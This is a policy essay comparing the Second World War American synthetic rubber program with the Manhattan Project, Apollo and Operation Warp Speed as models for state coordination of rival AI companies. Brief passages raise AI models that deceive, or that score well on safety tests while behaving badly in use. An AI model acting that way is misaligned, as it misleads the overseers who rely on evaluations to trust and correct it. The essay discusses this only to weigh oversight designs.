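# The Second World War synthetic rubber program as a model for state coordination of rival AI firms

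## The rubber crisis and the program that answered it, 1939–1955

A government that wanted to direct AI companies that already hold the leading technology might learn more from the American synthetic rubber program of the Second World War than from the much more famous Manhattan Project, the secret effort that built the atomic bomb. When the rubber program began, rival private companies already held the patents and the practical skill, and the state came to them with money and an urgent need.

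The program was a crash effort to replace natural rubber, nearly all of which the United States imported from Southeast Asia, with rubber made from petroleum and alcohol. The government paid for almost all of the 51 plants, and oil, chemical and tire companies built and ran them. Construction cost about $700 million. *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* (American Affairs, 2025) counts only construction and puts the program's cost at about a third of the Manhattan Project's. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) adds two years of running costs at about $2 million a day and arrives at a little over $2 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project.

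### Rubber and the stockpile

A tank required about a ton of rubber and a battleship 75 tons. About 70 percent of the rubber that American factories used went into tires, and the country had 27 million passenger cars. A war with Japan also threatened other imports, such as tin and manila hemp, but Field judges that no other material had both so few alternative sources and so few substitutes.

Natural rubber comes from the latex of a tropical tree, *Hevea brasiliensis*. Before the war, plantations in British Malaya, the Dutch East Indies and neighboring colonies grew about 96 percent of the world's supply. A new tree needs six or seven years before it can be tapped. Guayule, a desert shrub that also yields rubber and grows in Texas and California, needs about four. Once an enemy had cut the sea routes, no planting program could help in time. The United States would have to rely on rubber it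 had already bought or make synthetic rubber.

At the end of 1939 the United States had 125,800 long tons of rubber (2,240 pounds each) in stock, after consuming 591,000 that year. Serious buying began only when Germany was overrunning Western Europe. On June 28, 1940, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), the federal lending agency controlled by the Texas businessman Jesse Jones, set up the Rubber Reserve Company to buy rubber. *Functions of Rubber Reserve* (Hucks, 1947) reports contracts for 800,000 long tons in 1940 and 1941. But civilian factories were also using more rubber, and at the end of 1941 the stockpile held 503,000 long tons, with another 100,000 at sea.

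Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941 and took Singapore in February 1942. Between those dates, American buyers shipped out the roughly 114,000 tons of rubber they could still get. In the *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, which President Roosevelt ordered that summer, Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) put the loss at 90 percent of normal supply; Field puts it at 97 percent. The stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,152 tons. Americans had consumed 781,259 tons in 1941, so the peak would have covered less than ten months at that rate, and the needs of the army and the allies were still growing. Imports over the next four years totaled 583,053 tons, a little over half the amount imported in 1941 alone.

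Conant and his two colleagues estimated the country's rubber supply and needs for the eighteen months from July 1942. The country had 578,000 tons on hand and could expect 53,000 more from abroad. Military and other essential uses would take 842,000 tons, with nothing allotted for private car tires. Synthetic rubber had to cover the shortfall of 211,000 tons, but most of the plants needed to make it did not yet exist when the committee reported in September.

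Field thinks the stockpile could have been larger and blames Jones, who would not let Rubber Reserve pay more than 18.5 cents a pound. Jones wrote in his memoirs that higher bids would have led growers to hold rubber back in the hope of still better prices. But he could threaten the growers' cartel with an American synthetic industry, the plantations had plenty of spare capacity, and he told Roosevelt in September 1940 that the growers were anxious to sell. Field's argument about price is stronger than Jones's, although the shortage of ships would have limited any buyer.

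### What GR-S is, and which companies made it

Natural rubber consists of very long chains of a small molecule called isoprene, which has five carbon atoms. Chemists call the linking of small molecules into chains polymerization. In 1940 nobody could make isoprene cheaply in large amounts, so chemists worked with a close relative, butadiene, a gas with four carbon atoms. Butadiene and a smaller amount of styrene, a liquid made from benzene and ethylene, polymerize into chains that contain both, forming a general-purpose rubber fit for tires. I.G. Farben, the German chemical combine that developed this rubber, called it Buna S. The American government called it GR-S, for "government rubber-styrene".

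Styrene was the easier ingredient. Butadiene caused most of the trouble, and there were two main ways to get it. One starts from petroleum or natural gas. Butane, which is plentiful in natural gas, has the formula C₄H₁₀; butylene, a by-product of gasoline refining, is C₄H₈; butadiene is C₄H₆. A refiner therefore has to strip four hydrogen atoms from butane or two from butylene, which takes high temperatures and a catalyst. The other way starts from alcohol, and joins two molecules that have two carbon atoms each while removing water and hydrogen:

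2 C₂H₅OH → C₄H₆ + 2 H₂O + H₂

The alcohol could come from grain, molasses or petroleum. The choice between oil and farm alcohol became the program's most bitter political dispute in 1942. The choice also mattered militarily, because refiners needed butylene for high-octane aviation gasoline, and any butylene used for rubber was unavailable for fuel.

GR-S was a close but imperfect substitute for natural rubber. Its treads lasted about 90 percent as long, and it took about a third longer to process in the factory. Manufacturers could build a car tire entirely from GR-S, but heavy truck and combat tires, which made up about 70 percent of the army's requirements, still needed some natural rubber in the sidewalls and carcass. The natural rubber stockpile therefore kept shrinking even after the synthetic plants were running well, and was down to 93,650 tons by the end of 1944.

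Three industries divided the work. Oil companies were to make most of the butadiene, and the chemical company Union Carbide was to make some from alcohol. Chemical companies, including Dow and Koppers, made styrene. The "Big Four" tire companies, Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber, ran most of the copolymer plants, which turned butadiene and styrene into rubber, and made tires from it. No company handled every stage. Standard Oil of New Jersey came closest to a dominant position, since it held the American rights to Buna S through its prewar dealings with I.G. Farben. The stages had to keep pace with one another. In September 1942 butadiene was behind the rest, so every delay in producing it reduced the amount of rubber the country would get.

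### From 100,000 tons to pilot plants and back, 1940–1941

In May 1940, with the French army collapsing, Roosevelt set up a National Defense Advisory Commission to plan mobilization, and one of its committees took up synthetic rubber. The rubber manufacturers' association polled its industry and suggested capacity for 25,000 tons a year. Standard Oil's representative objected that a program of that size would be worse than none, because it would fill the small market for specialty rubbers and drive out the companies whose development work a tire-rubber industry would need.

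On July 17 the committee settled on 100,000 tons, at a cost of roughly $100 million. According to *Synthetic Rubber*, a critical study for a Senate subcommittee by the economist Robert Solo (1959), the members reached that number by asking each company how much capacity it would like to engineer and adding up the answers. The plan rose to 150,000 tons when Firestone and U.S. Rubber made further offers, and fell again when Standard put 30,000 tons of its own on hold. Solo is scathing about this as a way of governing, but he concedes that only the companies were showing any initiative.

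The commission had no money of its own and had to go to Jones, who took over the whole matter as a condition of his help. In November 1940 he met the company executives and asked, "What do you think can be done for about $30 million?" The figure was soon cut to $25 million, enough for about 40,000 tons of capacity. No technical or military analysis supported it. Solo fairly points out that, given what people knew in 1940, the 100,000-ton figure was hardly better reasoned.

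The companies submitted their proposals by January 15, 1941, but received no immediate reply. In late February Jones's deputy, William Clayton, gave Frank Howard, the Standard Oil executive who had pressed hardest for a program, a memorandum concluding that the rubber already in sight would last three years. On March 28 the RFC offered a substitute of four pilot plants and no butadiene plants. Each pilot plant would have a capacity of 2,500 tons but would have to produce only 625 tons a year. The offer became known as the shadow plan because so little of the program was left.

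The companies took their case to the Office of Production Management, which had succeeded the advisory commission and was headed by William Knudsen of General Motors. Howard argued that the industry would need two years or more to produce substantial output, and that drawings and empty buildings would hardly shorten the wait. The war strengthened his case, as German armies were advancing again in North Africa and the Balkans and sinkings by submarines had reached a new peak. On May 9 Knudsen wrote to Jones that the government should decide at once on plants for 40,000 tons and keep open the possibility of 100,000 or 200,000.

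Jones agreed. On May 21, 1941, the RFC called seven companies to Washington: Standard Oil, the Big Four, Du Pont and Union Carbide. The government would now pay for the plants in full and own them. Someone at the meeting suggested bringing in a leading engineer to supervise the program, but the suggestion was not adopted. Ten months after the first plan, the country had a program less than half as large. Work began on three GR-S plants by September, but when Japan attacked in December, nobody had started building any of the main butadiene plants.

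### Expansion, the common recipe and the sale

After Pearl Harbor the targets rose almost month by month. Jones persuaded Roosevelt to raise the target to 120,000 tons. On January 12, 1942 the government announced 400,000, and in March it raised the plan toward 700,000. Jones told a Senate committee that he had suggested the later increases and that the War Production Board had approved each one. By the middle of the year, Hucks records, planned capacity stood at 805,000 tons, about twenty times the May 1941 figure. GR-S accounted for 705,000 tons. The rest was 60,000 tons of butyl, a Standard Oil rubber that holds air well and suits inner tubes, and 40,000 tons of neoprene, an oil-resistant rubber from Du Pont.

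Under the plan of late 1940, each tire company was to choose its own rubber, and Goodyear and Goodrich had started out with rubbers of their own. An industry of that size could not easily run on several versions of its main product, so the companies and the government agreed on a common recipe for GR-S. *The Synthetic Rubber Project*, a Library of Congress history by Technical Reports and Standards, dates the agreement to March 26, 1942. A tire factory could then use rubber from any of the plants without adjusting to a new material. Each of the Big Four had also designed its own polymerization plant, and Rubber Reserve did not decide on a standard design for later plants until May. It did so chiefly to save scarce materials. Conant and his colleagues seriously doubted that this compromise kept the best ideas of the four, and pointed out that no one had ever operated such a plant.

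By the summer Congress had lost patience, and in July it voted to create a separate agency to make rubber from farm alcohol. Roosevelt vetoed the bill on August 6 and appointed the Rubber Survey Committee, chaired by the financier Bernard Baruch. Its other members were James Conant, president of Harvard, and Karl Compton, president of MIT. The committee reported on September 10 and recommended putting a single official in charge of everything to do with rubber. Within days Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, president of the Union Pacific Railroad, as Rubber Director. Bradley Dewey succeeded him.

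The country nearly ran short of rubber the next year, as production of butadiene from petroleum was far behind schedule. Synthetic rubber production caught up with wartime demand in the second quarter of 1944 and totaled about 770,000 tons that year. Dewey resigned that summer and recommended that the government abolish his office. At the end of the war, annual output was on course to exceed a million tons.

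The government kept the synthetic rubber industry as a monopoly for about a decade after the war, with a brief return to emergency production during the Korean War. It sold the main plants to private companies in the mid-1950s.

### Who was in charge

For most of 1942 at least four federal offices had a hand in synthetic rubber.

Congress had authorized the RFC to borrow on the credit of the United States, up to a generous ceiling, by issuing its own bonds. Jones could therefore commit large sums without seeking an appropriation each time, and this, more than any expertise in rubber, was why every planner had to persuade him.

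Rubber Reserve, a subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), began by buying and storing natural rubber. From 1941 it also negotiated with companies over who would build which plant, what the government would pay for the product, and how the companies would share their patents. Another RFC subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, held formal title to the plants. Rubber Reserve had very little technical staff and relied on one part-time adviser and on committees drawn from the industry.

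The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942 to replace Knudsen's office, had broader powers, covering the whole economy. Under Donald Nelson it set the overall target for rubber and decided which construction projects got scarce materials, so a butadiene plant with a signed contract from Rubber Reserve might still have to wait for steel. The Board could also order civilian industries to change what they made. Early in 1942, for example, it required whisky distillers to switch 60 percent of their capacity to industrial alcohol.

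Harold Ickes, as Petroleum Coordinator, organized the oil industry for war and had to provide for aviation gasoline as well as rubber. Rubber Reserve approached refiners through his office but kept the power to choose among them and sign contracts. This division of authority became a problem in February 1942, when Ickes's officials proposed a "quickie" butadiene program. They wanted to move idle refinery equipment between companies, treat the refineries as a single production system, and soon be making about 200,000 tons of butadiene a year, though at high cost. They needed authority that Rubber Reserve was unwilling to give up. Rubber Reserve neither accepted the plan nor quite rejected it, and over the following months refineries found other uses for the equipment and staff. Conant and his colleagues concluded that the conflict between the two offices had delayed new butadiene plants. They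 recommended adding a smaller version of the scheme, for 100,000 short tons, to the existing program.

To fix the wider confusion, they proposed putting research, construction and operation under one administrator inside the War Production Board, with a proper technical staff. The administrator would control how and when the oil-based butadiene plants were built, and the Petroleum Coordinator would supervise them once they were running. Money would still come through Jones's agencies, at least at first. In practice, Jeffers had an office within the board but bypassed Nelson and reported to the White House. This left the lines of authority somewhat tangled, though it helped him win disputes over materials.

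### How a government-owned plant worked

Tire companies that ran GR-S plants in 1943 had usually put none of their own capital into building them. Under an arrangement that officials now call government-owned, contractor-operated, a company generally designed the plant and built it with RFC money, and the government held the title. The company then leased the plant for five years at one dollar a year, hired the workers and managed production. The government paid the company's expenses in full, plus a fee. The RFC had also agreed to buy the output at a negotiated price, so the company did not have to find a market. About 95 percent of peak wartime production came from plants financed this way, according to American Affairs.

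The dollar rent was less of a gift than it looks. A commercial rent would have achieved little, because the operator would have entered it as a cost and the government would have reimbursed it.

Jones's first scheme, of November 1940, required the companies to put up at least a quarter of the construction cost and bid a fixed selling price per pound. The RFC would buy the rubber at that price and sell it back to them at the going rate for natural rubber. Each company would have kept any savings from a cheaper method and borne any loss from bidding too low. The bids came in higher than the RFC liked, probably because no American company had made this rubber on a large scale and nobody knew what it would cost. The 1941 contracts moved that risk from the companies to the Treasury.

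Suppose a plant costs $10 million a year to run and the company operating it earns a fixed fee of $300,000. If costs rise to $12 million, the government pays $12.3 million and the company still earns $300,000. If an engineer instead cuts them to $9 million, the government pays $9.3 million and the fee stays the same. The contract makes it safe for a manager to start quickly with an untested process, but it offers no direct reward for running that process more cheaply afterwards. The tire companies still had a reason to care about quality, because they had to make tires from the rubber they produced.

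Some evidence suggests that the missing reward mattered. In *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?*, Streb compared the German and American synthetic rubber industries and found that I.G. Farben, which faced fixed prices, improved its efficiency more than the American companies did under cost-plus contracts. The two countries differed in many ways besides their contracts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the fee, but the result is in the direction the contract terms would predict.

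## The case for rubber as the better precedent for AI

People who want a wartime model for government and AI usually choose the Manhattan Project. The habit predates AI. Gross and Sampat (2022) observe in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that scholars and policymakers who treat wartime research as a template for other problems often invoke the atomic bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a national AI effort might resemble the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program, and lists a review of past nationalizations among the research still needed. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

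Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of AI with the rubber program. An essay on advanced AI in the Hamiltonian Journal mentions rubber only as something American primacy no longer relies on. The case for rubber therefore has to be pieced together from histories of the program, earlier attempts to copy it and proposals for AI, none of which contains the whole argument.

### Who already knew how to do it

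The Manhattan Project began after scientists warned the Roosevelt administration that an atomic bomb was probably possible and that Germany was probably already building one, according to the National WWII Museum's *Innovating for Victory*. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said a bomb could never be built without turning the whole United States into a factory. No company had a product to build on, so the government had to gather scientists and pay them to find out whether a bomb would work. The effort eventually took 125,000 workers.

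Rubber companies in 1941 were much further along. Buna S dated from 1929, and Standard Oil held the American rights to it. In 1940 *Time* magazine reported that Standard was ready to make butyl and that Goodrich would sell tires made from its own synthetic. Some tire companies had small pilot plants.

The companies had no reason to build large synthetic rubber plants. In December 1941 Time's *Homemade Rubber* put the cost of synthetics at two to four times that of natural rubber, which sold for 22.5 cents a pound. Replacing the 600,000 tons that Americans used in a year would take $100 million to $200 million in new plants and at least $30 million more for research. That research would probably make the existing methods obsolete, so a company that built early risked owning an outdated plant. The market was also small, since synthetic rubber made up less than 1 percent of American consumption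 that year. The state removed the risk of building early by providing the money, and it created a market by ordering the rubber.

AI companies are in a similar position with regard to knowledge. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) finds that current spending on AI is roughly as large as spending on the Manhattan Project and the space race, but that private industry is paying and employs most of the talent. To start the way the Manhattan Project did, a government would have to hire researchers away from the leading companies and then rebuild models those companies already have. If it followed the rubber program instead, it would begin with what the companies can do and ask what is missing.

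The rubber program was difficult. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* describes engineers designing enormous plants from little more than small laboratory experiments, and likens this to building a Flying Fortress, a heavy bomber, from the experience of flying a kite. But the engineers knew what they were trying to make, and German drivers were already using synthetic rubber tires. AI companies know how to train larger models, but they cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do or whether they can control it. To that extent, AI still involves an open scientific question, as the atomic bomb did.

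### Connecting companies without merging them

The government linked the companies' plants and settled on a common recipe, but it did not merge the companies. Goodyear's chemists went on working for Goodyear, and the Big Four went on selling tires under their own names. After the government sold the plants, the buyers competed in making rubber too. People with different employers still did a great deal of work together. Technical Reports and Standards holds 8,000 reports of meetings, research and tire tests that companies, universities and government laboratories produced between 1942 and 1953.

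In "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading AI labs will "voluntarily" merge under government leadership. Under the rubber model, they would not need to merge. If one company had the best way to protect its models from theft and another had the best test for detecting deception by a model, the government could license both methods and supply them to every company in the program. It could also pay for secure data centers and set common safety tests, while each company continued to train its own models.

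*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal with wider aims, lends this approach some support. It recommends a partnership between the US government, its allies and AI companies. The companies would oppose a purely state-run project, which could shut them out of the most advanced work, and the government has no obvious way to compel them. The Defense Production Act, the main law it might rely on, is designed mainly to make companies fill government orders before any others, and gives officials little power to direct their work. The proposal concludes that companies are most likely to help willingly if they can profit. It also predicts that the US government would make the final decisions after consulting the others. The government held roughly the same power in the rubber program, because the RFC controlled the money and the War Production Board controlled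 the steel.

AI companies are harder to coordinate in one respect, because they do not need one another as the rubber companies did when no company handled every stage from oil to tire. A frontier AI company buys chips and often rents data centers, but it trains the whole model itself, as its rivals do. The Big Four are the closer parallel, since they all ran the same kind of plant and competed for the same drivers. They accepted a single recipe, but by then the government owned the plants and bought all the rubber they made.

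### Rubber, the bomb and AI side by side

| | Synthetic rubber | Manhattan Project | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the knowledge at the start | Oil, chemical and tire companies, building on German research | Physicists, mostly at universities | Frontier AI companies |
| What was uncertain | Whether small-scale processes would work in full-size plants, and soon enough | Whether anyone could build a bomb at all | What new models will be able to do, and whether people can control them |
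| Who owned the plants | The government; companies ran them | The government; companies and universities ran them | AI companies and their cloud suppliers own the data centers |
| Who was the customer | The government, which resold the rubber for military and civilian products | The US military | Businesses, consumers and governments |
| How secret it was | Largely public, though companies guarded their know-how | Secret even from Congress as a body | Products are public; most leading companies keep their models and training methods secret |
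| How success was measured | Tons of usable rubber by a given date | A working bomb before Germany had one | No agreed measure |
| How it ended | The government sold the main plants to companies in the mid-1950s | A civilian government commission took over in 1947 | Unresolved |

Plant ownership does little to distinguish the rubber program from the Manhattan Project. Du Pont and Union Carbide took part in the rubber program and also ran government-owned plants for the Manhattan Project, so both programs combined state and company work. The better reasons for preferring rubber as a precedent are the differences in who the customers were and what happened after the war.

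Only the military wanted an atomic bomb, but rubber had a huge civilian market before the war and would have one again, so the companies could expect to use their new skills in peacetime. AI companies already sell to businesses and ordinary users, and a state program would have to run alongside that trade. Governments have sometimes shaped a young industry by buying from it. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* reports that the Apollo program and the Minuteman missile program used more than 95 percent of the chips made in 1965. Rubber Reserve had similar influence as the buyer of GR-S. The government would have much less influence over AI companies because they have many other customers.

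In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the bomb project's plants, and nuclear weapons remained a government monopoly. The rubber program, unlike the bomb project, offers an example for a government that wants to direct AI companies during an emergency and have them compete again afterwards.

The Manhattan Project is a more useful precedent than the rubber program for guarding AI companies' secrets. Part of its money went into an account kept secret from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress. The rubber program, by contrast, went through repeated congressional hearings, and in late 1942 two journals of the American Chemical Society described the technical side of the new industry, according to Time's *Post-Baruch Report*. This openness did little harm, because Germany had invented Buna S and had nothing to gain by stealing it. AI companies, however, have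 a great deal that foreign rivals would like to steal.

Measuring success would also be harder. With the help of about two dozen technical experts, Conant, Compton and Baruch needed only 35 days to work out how much rubber the country had, how much it would need and what was holding up the plants. A similar committee could count chips if an AI program were meant to produce more computing capacity, but it would have no comparable unit for measuring safety. It could compare scores on safety tests, but a model can do well on those and still behave badly in use.

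### Earlier attempts to copy the program

Policymakers have looked to the rubber program for lessons since the 1950s, at first treating it as a warning. In its foreword to Solo's study, the Senate subcommittee hoped the findings would help prevent similar mistakes in comparable programs then under way or being considered.

The energy crisis of the 1970s improved the program's reputation. Samuelson (1976), in *The U.S. government synthetic rubber program, 1941-1955*, examined it for the Energy Research and Development Administration, then the federal agency in charge of energy research. He wanted lessons about commercialization, the step from a working process to an industry that uses it. American rubber companies had been stuck at that step in 1941. Synthetic fuels, the substitutes for oil and gas made from coal or shale, were in much the same state in the 1970s. Germany had made oil from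 coal during the war, but nobody in the United States could yet do it at a price that would compete with imports.

In July 1979 President Carter proposed an Energy Security Corporation, which would invest $88 billion to produce substitutes for 2.5 million barrels of imported oil a day by 1990. In *United States Jaycees Remarks*, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, he called it an "extra-Government agency" like the one that had produced synthetic rubber. Carter seems to have wanted to copy that agency's freedom from ordinary procedure. The two bodies were only loosely alike, because Rubber Reserve was a government corporation under Jones's control, while the new corporation would sit outside the executive branch.

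The methods were closer. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Import Reduction Program* (1979), the corporation could offer loans, price guarantees and purchase agreements, and could own a limited number of plants that companies would operate. It would build production capacity and do no research.

*The Carter Energy Plan* (Heritage Foundation, 1979) rejected the analogy with wartime rubber. It argued that in the war the whole country had mobilized, Japan had cut off the only supply of rubber, and there was no alternative and no domestic industry to compete with. The rubber industry was also tiny beside the petroleum industry of 1979. This slightly overstates the wartime shortage, since the country had a stockpile and could reclaim scrap, but later events supported the point about urgency. Congress did create a Synthetic Fuels Corporation, but by the time of Heritage's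 *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985), many people saw it as an agency without a mission, because energy efficiency, new oil discoveries outside the Persian Gulf and falling prices had weakened the case for it.

Most of these objections also apply to AI. No enemy has cut off the supply, and private companies are already selling the product on an enormous scale. A rubber-style program would at least work through the existing companies rather than set up a state competitor. But it would need a danger that both the companies and the public still took seriously several years later.

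The latest revival of the rubber precedent concerns critical minerals, most of which China supplies. American Affairs presents the rubber program as a model for building supply chains quickly. It lists political support first among the program's lessons, because early advocates had failed to win it before the war. Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026), which summarizes Field's research, says that until February 1941 officials saw synthetic rubber research as an overpriced favor to petrochemical companies. Public money for AI companies, which are far richer, would surely meet the same suspicion.

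The American Affairs article also recommends that government use industry's expertise without letting companies bend the program to their own interests, and that it put one authority in charge, which the country lacked until September 1942. Both lessons apply fairly easily to AI, but the advice on stockpiles is harder to transfer. The article argues for filling the US reserve of strategic materials, which covers about 40 percent of military needs and 8 percent of civilian demand. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a reserve of advanced chips, which would be out of date within a few years.

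*Flexibility and Failure* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) draws a different lesson from this history. It credits the country's "multitude of responses" to the shortage and recommends that the government try substitutes, new suppliers and new technology together. The government did try many responses at once, but it limited variation within the synthetic rubber program. The program used a common recipe, and in the summer of 1942 a War Department engineer named Jack Madigan pushed through a ban on further changes in technology. That was sensible when the country needed a known product by a fixed date. AI researchers do not yet know which methods will keep powerful models under control, so a government that settled on one early might stop companies from finding a better one.

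## The case for a Manhattan Project, and for other models

The best-known official call for a national AI project came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in all mental work and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All twelve members voted for the report.

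The commission proposed that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest rank in the federal system for ordering defense supplies, so that manufacturers would fill those orders first. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had mostly left the details to the executive branch. He wanted the United States to get to AGI first. Asked about the danger of losing control of it, he acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

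Apart from the name, this is close to the rubber program. Rubber Reserve also signed contracts with existing companies, and the War Production Board also decided whose orders for steel came first. Neither of the commission's two measures would merge the companies, move their researchers or make their work secret. In November 2026 the commission added narrower proposals. They include independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) before Americans use them in sensitive settings, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

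### A single project under government control

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a much fuller case in Situational Awareness. He mainly predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but he also thinks the country will need one.

Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft might justify the project by itself. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He doubts that a private company can keep Chinese intelligence from stealing the weights. Protecting them would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure government rooms and physical defense of the data centers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that similarly concluded that companies may be unable to prevent theft by well-resourced states without government help.

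Aschenbrenner also wants a proper chain of command. He compares a chief executive in charge of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to one with his own nuclear arsenal. Governments abuse power too, but they have courts, elections and generals who may refuse an illegal order. AI companies have only their own governance arrangements, which he says failed their first test.

A single project could also ease the pressure to race. Suppose researchers see signs that the next model might misbehave and want to delay training by three months. A company that waits may lose its place to a rival that does not, so all the leading companies would have to agree to wait. A single project could make that decision alone, and could use part of an American lead over China to work on safety. The whole argument rests on Aschenbrenner's expectation that superintelligence will make the entire American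 arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and on his view that a democratic government should control anything that powerful.

The organization Aschenbrenner proposes would resemble the Army's wartime project less than the name suggests. Cloud companies, AI companies and the government would form a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, companies would develop civilian products, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner does not assume that the government would be competent. He recalls that the first federal uranium committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, after months of waiting. He is not confident that a new project would handle safety well, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

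Some on the left hold a similar view of the technology but reach a harsher conclusion about the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave in the hands of oligarchs. When readers took this as a plea to rescue the companies, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he meant expropriation.

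Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She asks what a centralized project would need to be safe, and her answer shows how little a chain of command achieves by itself. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to the leadership at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could forbid the training of a new model. She warns that a badly designed project might harm national security more than leaving AI to the companies would.

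### What neither wartime program had to do

The rubber program provided a chain of command only for production, and only from September 1942. Jeffers could win disputes over steel, but nobody had to decide who might use the rubber against whom. The program operated largely in public. It also faced the opposite of a race, because the companies would not build large plants until the government paid. The program therefore offers little guidance to an official who wants to slow down several rich companies that are already competing hard.

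The Manhattan Project is not much more helpful as a model for ending a race between companies, since no American company was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942. The project's secrecy was also imperfect, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

AI companies have recently tried to address the AI race on their own. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to slow down, and that OpenAI paused training of its strongest models. Executives of leading AI companies reached a safety agreement with President Trump on September 29, while bills for binding rules made no progress in Congress. These steps weaken the claim that only a merger could produce a pause. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company can abandon one as soon as it thinks a rival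 has pulled ahead.

Companies did much of the work of the Manhattan Project. Du Pont ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kuiken says that the Manhattan Project and Apollo "were all contracts with industry". This slightly overstates the case, because the Army also employed its own officers and many university scientists. The economist Sebastien Laye gives a more accurate account in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He writes that companies were essential to uranium enrichment and to the lunar module, but that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work and seldom bought anything off the shelf. On his account, the choice between the Manhattan Project and the rubber program as models is mostly about who directs the engineering.

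### Apollo and Warp Speed

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo moon program to the Manhattan Project as a model. Each cost about 0.4 percent of national income a year, and the same share of today's economy would be about $100 billion. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which was secret, military and aimed at a single use, Apollo was public and civilian, and it produced guidance and propulsion technology that both companies and the armed forces could use.

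Chessen and Martell's argument depends on what kind of technology AGI would be. They think it will be valuable in countless fields, so the advantage will go to the country that spreads it best through its economy. If it were a wonder weapon, the country that built it first would win. People adopt technology they trust, they argue, and a secret military project would undermine that trust. Their warning is nuclear power, which they say has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but which the public has never quite separated from the bomb. They would therefore fund AI education, civilian uses such as health care, safety research, new sources of energy, and technical approaches that companies are neglecting.

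Apollo is a strange name for Chessen and Martell's proposal. NASA had a single customer and a clear test of success, which was to land people on the moon and bring them home before 1970. The proposal has seven broad objectives and no equivalent test. It also doesn't explain how a civilian agency would get companies to comply when they already know more than it does. The proposal is stronger as a case for openness than as a plan for directing an industry.

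Laye prefers Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production in 2020. He draws on a workshop at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, where six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered how far the government might go in developing advanced AI. They doubted that direct federal management on the scale of the Manhattan Project was feasible, because the talent is specialized and private companies are firmly in the lead, but they saw a gap in security that the government could fill.

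Under Laye's plan, the state would define the goal and the tests for whether it had been reached, coordinate computing power, protect the companies from spies, and pay for a few ambitious projects elsewhere. The goal would be an automated AI researcher able to compress ten years of progress into one. Laye was certain that the right effort would achieve this within a year, but he gave no calculation to support the prediction.

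Of the rival models, Warp Speed comes closest to the synthetic rubber program. Gross and Sampat note that the government backed several vaccine candidates at once and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. As in 1941, the state took the risk of building early while relying on the companies' knowledge. But Warp Speed supported competing vaccines, whereas the rubber program put its main effort behind one recipe. Gross and Sampat also observe that diagnostics, treatments and school safety had no equivalent program. A program built to deliver one kind of product can neglect related work, which for AI might well be safety.

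### A research office and a chip consortium

Gross and Sampat think the better wartime model for some problems is the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The agency organized civilian research for the war, and the Manhattan Project grew out of it. Between 1940 and 1945, the OSRD signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. The work included radar, rockets and antibiotics.

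The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) chose its problems together with the military, which would have to use the results. Where a problem was both urgent and uncertain, it paid several teams to try different solutions. It centralized work on complicated systems such as radar, but spread the search for malaria drugs among many investigators because they could divide it into separate tests. It also paid for production capacity and sent scientists to the front to help soldiers use new equipment. The government closed OSRD after the war.

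Gross and Sampat had Covid and climate change in mind, and they are cautious about applying the OSRD model even to those. OSRD had one main customer, while a response to either problem depends on many private firms and individuals. AI has the same difficulty. The model fits AI safety research better than AI development as a whole, because safety researchers can pursue several approaches at once. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar inside a centralized project, with a separate team for each line of safety research.

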